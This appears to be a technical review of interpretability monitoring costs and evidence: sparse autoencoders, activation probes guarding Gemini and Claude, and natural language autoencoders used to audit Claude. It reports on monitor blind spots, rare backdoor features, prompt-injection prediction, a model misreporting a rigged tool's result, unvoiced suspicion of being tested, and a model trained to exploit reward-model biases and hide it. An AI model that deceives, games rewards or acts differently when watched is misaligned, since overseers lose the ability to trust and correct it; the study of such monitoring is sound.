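The encoder has to score every feature to find out which ones are active, so sparsity saves nothing at this step. With a million features (1,048,576) at one site of Gemma 3 27B, it takes

2 × 5,376 × 1,048,576 ≈ 11.3 billion operations per token,

about a fifth of the 54 billion in a forward pass. With 16,384 features, it takes 176 million, or 0.3%. Decoding 100 active features adds only about a million.

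| Features per site | One site | One site in each of 62 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.3% of a forward pass | 20% |
| 262,144 | 5% | 324% |
| 1,048,576 | 21% | 1,290% |

A dictionary of a billion features at one site would take as much compute per token as 200 forward passes.

The per-use cost *v* is therefore high for a company that runs whole dictionaries on all its traffic. A company that already knows which feature it wants can calculate only that feature, which takes as little compute as a simple probe.

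Compute is hardly an obstacle to occasional inspection. At ten tokens per line, a 50,000-line program has 500,000 tokens, and encoding them all with a million-feature autoencoder takes as much compute as running the model over another 100,000 tokens. But with 100 active features per token, this produces 50 million activations, which nobody can interpret until somebody has described the features.

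### Labelling millions of features

Language models now write most of the descriptions. In the procedure of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, one model reads 40 short passages that activate a feature, with the relevant words marked, and writes a sentence about what they have in common. A second model then uses the sentence to make predictions about other passages, and its accuracy becomes the label's score. There are several versions of this test:

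- in detection, the model says whether a passage activates the feature;
- in fuzzing, it says whether the marked words in a passage fit the label;
- in simulation, it predicts how strongly each token activates the feature.

The cost of labelling and scoring features has fallen quickly. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that doing this for 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. The table gives more recent figures, scaled to a million features. The scoring rows assume 100 passages per feature.

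| Task | Model | Cost per million features |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a label in one attempt | GPT-4o-mini | $170–210 |
| Writing a label in one attempt | GPT-4o | $2,800–3,500 |
| Writing, testing and revising a label | GPT-4o-mini | $6,100 |
| Scoring by detection | Llama 70B (2024) | $5,900 |
| Scoring by detection | Jev (2026) | $580 |
| Scoring by simulation | Jev (2026) | $9,300 |

The costs of single attempts come from *Semantic Regexes* (2025). Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, calculated the costs for Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Chen projects only $74 per million features for detection, using much less text per feature. Actual projects can cost far more than such projections. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) spent about $50 on 540 features, or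 about $93,000 per million, and nine-tenths of that went on scoring.

Counting one dictionary of 262,144 features at each of the three sites in every layer, Gemma 3 27B has about 49 million features. Labeling all of them with GPT-4o-mini, with one attempt per feature, would cost about $10,000. Labels that an agent tests and revises would cost about $300,000.

It isn't clear that having an agent revise feature labels is worth the money. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent write test sentences for a label, measure the feature's response and revise the label up to four times. A revised label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and for 64% with GPT-4o-mini. They present the Gemini result as a consistent improvement, but a random ranking of four revisions and the original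 would put a revision first 80% of the time. Some revisions were clearly useful, such as one showing that a feature originally labeled "technology and troubleshooting" responded to informal French.

The scores are also open to doubt. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts features and their labels. In 91% of the passages that activated a feature, the strongest response fell on the middle token, because the software had cropped the text around it. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and the rule's score drops to 0.880 if the marks in the non-activating passages are placed at random. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a label is good. This doesn't show that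 the labels are bad, since the language models rarely followed the shortcut in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer.

People therefore still have to read some features themselves. At five minutes per feature, reading a million would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 working years. Reading a random sample of 1,000 takes 83 hours and gives a fair estimate of how many labels are right overall. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels and found that fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But a sample doesn't show whether any particular label is right, so if a safety decision depends on a feature that supposedly represents deception, somebody has to examine that feature closely.

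### Comparisons with simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder could be worth training if it helped with practical tasks, such as classifying text or controlling what a model writes, but the evidence from 2025 was discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites an update from that year by Google DeepMind's own interpretability team, titled "Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research". Another 2025 study trained classifiers on 113 datasets and found that sparse autoencoder features offered little advantage. Newer designs haven't changed this much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces one that beats the available alternatives on a standard benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

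Researchers steer a model toward a topic by holding a feature at a high value while the model writes. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, scores the resulting text on fluency, on following the user's instruction and on including the topic. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a set of simple methods, and asking the model to mention the topic worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels caused part of this failure. Instead of asking a language model to describe Gemma 2 9B's features, they matched the features to the tags that people gave Stack Exchange posts. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the strength of each feature separately. Steering then came close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but still did worse than prompting. The result suggests that the dictionaries contain more usable features than their automatic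 labels indicate. However, the method depends on human tags for common topics, the kind of supervision that dictionaries were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

A more basic objection is that the dictionaries may not contain the model's real concepts at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

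| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic label scores | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The "partly random" autoencoders still learned a lot. In one version, each dictionary entry could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, and in all versions the remaining parts trained normally. The experiment shows that the usual tests can't establish whether trained features are meaningful. It doesn't show that they are meaningless.

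Training a modest dictionary takes little compute. In the same experiments, each dictionary had 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and took about 12 hours to train on a single A100 chip. The Gemma suites took much more compute because they cover every layer, at several sizes and levels of sparsity.

### The case for discovery

Defenders reply that classification and steering are the wrong tests. Someone who trains a classifier must already know what to look for and have examples of it, whereas a sparse autoencoder can be trained without either. Google DeepMind reports that sparse autoencoders led its researchers to structures they hadn't predicted. This could be very useful for oversight, because a model's most dangerous behaviour may be one that nobody thought to test for. McDougall and colleagues released the second suite hoping that researchers would use it to debug strange behaviour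 and trace computations through large models. They say they are less excited about designing new kinds of sparse autoencoder. They still consider it an open problem to find tasks on which to compare sparse autoencoders with simple baselines.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando call finding the relevant features a central bottleneck, and their agent looks for features that respond differently to different groups of prompts. In one test on language families, the agent returned 3,394 candidates for Semitic languages, and a language model screened them and kept six. For harmful content, the agent found four features across the three layers searched. These results are useful, but the user supplied the topic each time, so a classifier trained on the same prompts might have worked as well. A stricter test would plant a behaviour in a model without telling an auditing agent what it is, then have the agent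 use the dictionary to find it.

Rare concepts are the greatest difficulty for the discovery argument. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them, including the JumpReLU kind used in both Gemma suites, recovered 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They found almost only the most common features, because reconstructing those reduces the training loss most. Sparse autoencoders may recover more features from real activations, but a backdoor that responds to one phrase in a billion would be among the rarest features and so likely to be missed.

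A wider dictionary picks up rarer features. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% were active fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with about 10% in a dictionary of 16,000. But doubling the number of features also doubles the work of encoding and labelling them, and rarer features have fewer examples from which to work out what they mean.

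## Activation probes monitoring Gemini and Claude

A developer with examples of what it wants to detect can train a probe for that one purpose, without a dictionary of features. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both done this to catch users who ask for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and researchers at both companies published detailed accounts in January 2026. The Google DeepMind work has informed probes that run in the public versions of Gemini. The added compute is small, about 1% in Anthropic's system, and nearly all of it is used by a language model that rechecks suspicious cases. But these results concern misuse by users, and there is much less evidence that probes can catch a model that is deceiving people.

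### Why a probe costs so little

The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The served model already computes the activations to produce its answer, so the probe adds only this sum. For Gemma 3 27B, the sum takes about 11,000 operations per token, compared with 54 billion for running a second model of the same size.

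Reading every layer instead of one takes about 670,000 operations per token, which is still only one part in 80,000 of a forward pass. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare such a probe with a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters, which would need about 8 billion operations per token. (Their own figure for the probe is 377,000, because they assume fewer and narrower layers than Gemma 3 27B has, but the conclusion is the same.)

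Probes have no information beyond the text a model processes. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a fixed model's activations depend only on that text, so a reader with unlimited computing power could reach any verdict that a probe reaches. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already done most of what is required.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, using around a millionth of the computation. But when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared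 with 55% for the best language model.

If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a monitor with those error rates would catch 43 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. No company would want to refuse 10,000 harmless requests to stop 43 harmful ones, but having a language model check the roughly 10,000 flagged conversations is practical. Both companies studied this approach, called two-stage monitoring.

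### Requests for cyberattacks in Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work, such as checking one's own code for weaknesses. The probes use activations from one layer, halfway through the model, and classify only the user's input.

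The researchers compared monitors by a weighted error rate. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions a weight of 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic, where even a low false-alarm rate affects many innocent users.

| Monitor | Weighted error | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks, short inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs |
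|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe (earlier design) | 3.53% | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Flash and Pro both have a slightly lower error than the probe in these results, although Kramár and colleagues describe their probes as performing better than language models. The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. When a missed attack counted 1 instead of 5, the same probe design had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The accuracy can fairly be called comparable,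 but the probe does worse in some settings. In conversations of several turns, it missed 26% of attacks and Flash missed 14%.

Long inputs caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and the long test prompts averaged over 900,000. A probe scores each token, then has to combine those scores into one for the whole prompt. Averaging works on short prompts, but a few high scores hardly affect an average over 900,000 tokens. Taking the highest score leads to false alarms, because some harmless token among a million is likely to score high by chance. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

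The chosen design combines the two. It calculates a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages:

score = max over *t* of (Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σ *α*ⱼ), with *j* running from *t* − 9 to *t*

Here *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, and *α*ⱼ is a learned weight for how much that token counts. With equal weights, one token that scores 8 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.1 and no alarm, while ten tokens in a row that score 3 would raise one. The full version has ten such sets of weights. It missed 3.0% of attacks in long inputs and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless ones, although its training data contained no long inputs.

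Training on long inputs also works. An attention probe trained this way reached a weighted error of 2.38%, but training it cost 22 times as much, because long inputs need so much memory. In a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, one layer's activations for a million tokens fill about 11 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a few thousand examples don't fit into the accelerators' memory and the software has to keep moving them in and out. This is a fixed cost, and it is small next to the cost of training Gemini itself. It matters mostly to researchers who train many probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, and an automated search tried about 2,500 designs.

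### When to consult a language model

The two-stage system for Gemini uses two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower one, the system treats the prompt as harmless, and if it is above the upper one, as an attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges only the prompts in between. The added cost per use is therefore

*v* = cost of the probe + share of uncertain cases × cost of the language model

The second term is much larger than the first, so the saving depends almost entirely on how often the probe is unsure. Kramár and colleagues report that consulting Flash on 8% of cases gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every case. These figures don't quite match, since 8% of cases would normally account for about a twelfth of the cost. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which is closer to a fiftieth. At either share,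 the system saves more than nine-tenths of the cost. The share in real traffic may also differ, because the test data contain far more attacks than ordinary use does.

Beyond the best setting, sending more cases to the language model raised the error, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. McKenzie and colleagues also found that a probe and a language model together outperformed either one alone for the same amount of compute, even when the language model was worse than the probe. These results suggest that the probe and the language model make different mistakes, although the error bars in the Gemini experiment are too wide to rank the best systems with certainty.

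### Constitutional Classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

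Cunningham and colleagues took several steps to reduce the compute their system needed. They first replaced the separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output with a single "exchange" classifier that judges the output in light of the input. This made the system more robust but used more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a linear probe replaced the smaller classifier.

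| System | Compute, relative to the last generation | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

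The probe uses activations from every layer of the guarded model and updates its score as the model writes. When the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for a second look, and the system flagged and refused 0.05% of queries.

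Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Relative to the last generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. The probe accounts for a factor of eight. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small classifier, at a third of the size, took about 0.33, and sending 10% of traffic on to the larger one added 0.10. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5% of traffic lowers the total from 0.43 to 0.055. The rest of the 40-fold reduction has other sources, including a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier, which alone cut compute by a factor of three.

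Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% if the system is applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This agrees with the other figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The same classifier would add about 5% to the cost of a model that is a fifth as expensive to run. The percentage overhead shrinks as the guarded model grows, provided that a small classifier can still judge the larger model's output.

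The flag rate of 0.05% is well below the first generation's 0.38%. It is a smaller improvement over the systems in the table, two of which refused slightly less traffic.

The red-teaming results are weak evidence that the probe made the system more robust. Red-teamers, people paid to look for ways past the safeguards, found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If that system were only as robust as the one with two classifiers, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, there would be roughly a 12% chance of finding so few.

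Tests on about 7,000 recorded attempts from earlier red-teaming are more informative. The probe alone nearly matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and combining the two worked better than either alone. It also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers also cut these conversations to at most 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about the very long inputs on which the simpler Gemini probes failed.

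### Measured delay and throughput

Operation counts leave out the time spent moving activations in memory, so they can understate how much a probe slows a model down. For a single layer, the effect is tiny. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gao found that copying out one layer's activations caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight, not counting the time to run the probe itself.

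In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 probes at once alongside Gemma 2 9B on a single A100 chip. They measured throughput (the amount of text produced per second) and the time per token for the slowest 1% of requests.

| 1,000 probes of one kind | Throughput kept | Increase in time per token, slowest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer | 98% | 1–2% |
| Linear, all 42 layers | 92–95% | 5–10% |
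| Small neural networks, all layers | 85% | 17% |
| Sparse autoencoder features, all layers and tokens | 66% | 96% |

Much of the slowdown comes from storing activations. Keeping the activations of all 42 layers until the end of the forward pass reduced throughput by 7% before any probe had used them. Processing each layer's activations as soon as the model computes them avoids most of this loss. A company would normally run far fewer than 1,000 probes, so its losses should be smaller. The experiment measured only how much the probes slow serving, so many of them had random weights, which take as long to run as trained ones.

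In separate accuracy tests on 24 classification tasks, linear probes averaged 83.8%. Probes built on a full dictionary of 16,000 sparse autoencoder features averaged 81.7% and used about 1,000 times as much memory. Spanioli and David's own design uses only about four such features per probe and combines them using a few logical operations, such as "this feature or that one, but not a third". It averaged 80.5% and kept 97% of throughput. It is about three points less accurate than linear probes, but a person can read its rule, which may make it worthwhile when someone has to explain an alarm. The rule is only as clear as the features' labels, which are sometimes vague and occasionally wrong.

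Escalating a conversation adds its own delay, because the second classifier has to process it. Cunningham and colleagues report the compute this takes but not the delay. Since only 5.5% of traffic is escalated, most users wouldn't notice the delay.

### Labels, red-teaming and retraining

When compute costs this little, human work makes up more of the total cost. The Gemini probes needed only 3,175 training examples, of which 1,928 were short attack prompts that cybersecurity experts selected and labelled. Another 1,401 such prompts were set aside for choosing thresholds and testing. At five minutes each, labelling all 3,329 would take about 280 hours. The experts also labelled harmless security questions that look like attacks.

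Language models can do much of this labelling when the category is easy to describe. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write and label their training conversations. It also labelled the existing conversations they used for testing, and its labels agreed closely with their own on the samples they checked by hand. As few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved the probe markedly. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, and a quarter of their dataset was enough. People still had to write the rules used to generate the dataset.

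Harmless examples are also needed, to set the threshold. Gao gives the minimum number for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below *α*:

*m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *α*)

A false-alarm limit of 5% requires 59 examples, and a limit of 0.05%, the flag rate of Anthropic's system, requires about 6,000. These are easy to collect from ordinary traffic, but they must be independent and resemble the traffic the monitor will later check. The limit is harder to keep for agents, because one task gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of at least one.

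Red-teaming took longer than labelling. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system, about ten months of full-time work for one person. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a successful attack. Cunningham and colleagues recommend repeating the red-teaming regularly, because automated tests cover only a limited set of cases.

A probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model, so each new model needs a new probe. The labelled examples can be reused, and retraining takes little compute. Running Gemma 3 27B over 3,175 examples of 10,000 tokens each takes less than a millionth of the compute used to train it, and fitting the probe adds little. The human labour is harder to estimate. People have to choose new thresholds, check the false-alarm rate and attack the system again, and neither company's paper reports how many hours this takes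 for each model. The work should grow with the number of models and the kinds of misuse covered, and much less with model size.

For a heavily used model, these costs are spread over very many conversations. A company that releases a new model every few months gets less use out of each round of testing, and the testing may delay the release.

### From misuse to deception

People can label misuse because the evidence is in the text. A security expert can read a request and say whether it asks for help with an attack. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model represents as true while it writes something else. Checking whether the answer is true isn't enough, since a model can make a mistake or mislead with a true statement. On questions that the model can answer but its supervisors can't, the supervisors can't even establish that an answer is false.

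Researchers can get around this by creating the deception themselves, for instance by instructing a model to lie about easily checked facts, so that they know which answers to label as lies. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, as showing that probes can reliably detect deceptive intent. But a probe trained on staged lies may have learned to recognize the instruction to lie, or the style of a role-play, and these may be missing when a model deceives without being told to. Canavan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when methods meant to find true statements tracked political leaning instead.

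Gao's experiments offer indirect evidence on how well probes predict what a model will do, rather than what a user has asked for. In one, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received a tool's output containing a planted instruction, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. One version of the probe scored a random unsafe attempt higher than a random safe one 92% of the time, but with the threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. The main version detected two. When Gao allowed 10% false alarms, the main version detected 20 but raised false alarms on 18.7% of safe attempts, nearly twice the limit.

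Probes can predict some other behaviour. In another of Gao's experiments, a probe detected 72% of the cases in which a model would refuse a request, with under 2% false alarms. The agent experiment was also small, and it tested whether an agent would follow someone else's instruction, not whether it would deceive. But it does show that a probe can have a good ranking score, the usual measure of its accuracy, and still be useless as a monitor at the false-alarm rate a company could tolerate. Serious deception may be far rarer than the behaviour in this experiment, which would require an even lower false-alarm rate.

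The second stage is also much less useful for detecting deception. A language model can resolve an uncertain result from a misuse probe by reading the conversation and judging whether the request is harmful, but when a deception probe flags an answer, a second model may be unable to tell from the text whether the answer is a lie or a mistake. The developer then has to check the claim independently, which may be impossible, or find out more about what the first model was computing when it wrote the answer.

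## Natural language autoencoders in audits of Claude

Researchers can investigate what a model was computing by training another model to describe its activations in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented Anthropic's version of this method. Anthropic had already used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing that model in February. The descriptions helped researchers trace one fault to its source in the training data, and they suggest that Claude sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. But they take a lot of compute to produce and contain many false details, so Anthropic uses them to form hypotheses about selected transcripts and then checks those hypotheses by other means.

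### Training a model to describe activations

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in English instead of using a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer has the same design as the model under study. Researchers insert an activation into its prompt where a word would normally go, and it writes four or five short passages about that activation. The reconstructor then estimates the original activation from those passages. It needs only the studied model's layers up to the one the activation came from, which is usually about two-thirds of the way through.

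Both start as copies of the studied model, but a plain copy has never met an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense about it. Training therefore has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model would probably be attending to at the point where each snippet breaks off.
2. The researchers fine-tune the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.
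3. In the second stage, which needs no summaries, the verbalizer describes new activations and the reconstructor rebuilds each one from its description.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to close reconstructions. At the same time, ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to get closer to the original.

The second stage minimizes

loss = average of ‖*h* − *AR*(*z*)‖²

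where *h* is the activation, *z* is its description and *AR*(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. To report the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always producing the average. With the summaries alone, the pair scores about 0.3 or 0.4, and the finished versions for three Claude models score 0.6 to 0.8.

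This loss does not require the description to be readable or true. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The summaries prevent this at the start, and a penalty for moving too far from their style helps prevent it later.

### What a description costs

*NLA Models*, a collection by the user kitft on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains a verbalizer with 27 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 19 billion for Gemma 3 27B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the Gemma 3 27B autoencoder took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the usual training precision, so this run took no more than 2.1 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than 0.1% of the compute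 used to train Gemma, but up to 15 times as much as was used to train one sparse autoencoder with 262,144 features.

The fixed cost *F* is therefore modest for a single layer, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the whole procedure may take prohibitive time and compute for the largest models. Each further improvement also takes more training, because the variance explained grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If a tenfold increase in steps added 0.1, adding another 0.1 would take another tenfold increase.

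The per-use cost is the greater obstacle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the length of a description at about 500 tokens. Their appendix asks for training summaries of at most 150–200 words, or roughly 200–270 tokens, and the version in the Opus 4.6 audit wrote 256 tokens. Because the verbalizer is as large as the studied model, each token it writes takes about as much compute as a token of the original answer:

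relative cost = tokens read × tokens per description / tokens in the answer

Reading 50 tokens of a 2,000-token answer therefore costs 50 × 500 / 2,000, or 12.5 times as much as writing the answer.

| What the verbalizer reads | Overhead with 250-token descriptions | Overhead with 500-token descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 25,000% | 50,000% |
| 50 tokens of every answer | 625% | 1,250% |
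| 50 tokens of one answer in 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.3% |

These figures exclude the compute for a grader that reads the descriptions. The figures don't improve as models grow, because the verbalizer grows with the studied model. A smaller verbalizer would change that. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter verbalizer read activations from larger models better than verbalizers matched to those models did.

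Compute is a bigger obstacle than delay. A company with enough chips could generate all 50 descriptions at once, in a quarter of the time needed to write the answer. But no company could multiply its running costs by 13 to monitor every conversation. Checking one answer in 1,000 is affordable and shows roughly how often a behaviour occurs, but it can't stop a harmful answer among the other 999. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and a 50,000-line program has some 500,000. The method suits audits, in which investigators choose a few transcripts and can wait for the results.

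### Findings in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the user wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room while they drank vodka at 3 a.m., and Claude answered in Russian. The mention of vodka did not seem to be the cue, because the autoencoder's descriptions already referred to Russian at the word "next", before the vodka came up, and Claude still answered in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne. In four other transcripts, the descriptions also referred to the eventual language well before Claude switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

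This finding had direct practical value because a developer can repair faulty data once it knows what to look for. How much work the descriptions saved is less clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which still calls the tool an "activation oracle", reports that a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the same word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that nobody would have known what to ask a method that answers set questions. Neither publication reports how many hours the investigation took.

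The audit also examined an apparent lie. A rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491, and Claude told the user that the tool had returned 491. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on it. They mentioned deception only after Claude had given the false report. An attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an output, confirmed that the number came from the earlier calculation. The descriptions helped to distinguish a planned deception from a discrepancy that Claude noticed too late, but the researchers still needed the graph to establish the cause.

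Anthropic's other main use of the method was to look for cases where Claude was aware of being tested but didn't say so. A safety test is less useful if the model recognizes it, because the model may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model so often said it might be in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had an AI grader check the descriptions generated for those tokens for references to testing. They flagged a response if even one description mentioned testing.

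Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the method flagged signs that Claude suspected it was being tested: on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Claude never voiced this suspicion in the destructive-actions test.

Sampling tokens at random can easily miss the evidence. In a test that gives Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude openly mentioned a test in more responses than the method flagged. If the evidence sits in 20 tokens of a 2,000-token answer, 50 random tokens have only about a 40% chance of including any of them.

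Nobody can check these measurements against what Claude believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test prompts more realistic and, separately, strengthened or weakened the activations associated with testing. The share of flagged responses generally moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the results would look the same if the activations encoded only artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. This objection undermines claims about Claude's beliefs, but developers can still use the measurements to make tests more realistic, whichever interpretation is right.

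The question also affects how far to trust the rest of the audit. When Anthropic suppressed one of the activation patterns associated with testing, misaligned behaviour rose moderately in its automated audits, mainly as cooperation with misuse. Written reasoning may become a poorer guide as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

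### An AI auditor and a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could use the descriptions to find a hidden motive on its own. The agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. The company had first trained this model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the reward models used to train chatbots. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model put chocolate into recipes because the study claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

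The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, the auditor had to show in its final report that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits such as the chocolate.

Auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even if they had other interpretability tools. A typical successful auditor provoked one of the odd habits, read the autoencoder's descriptions across the response and found references to known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably raise the success rate in any set-up. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for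 the idea that connected them.

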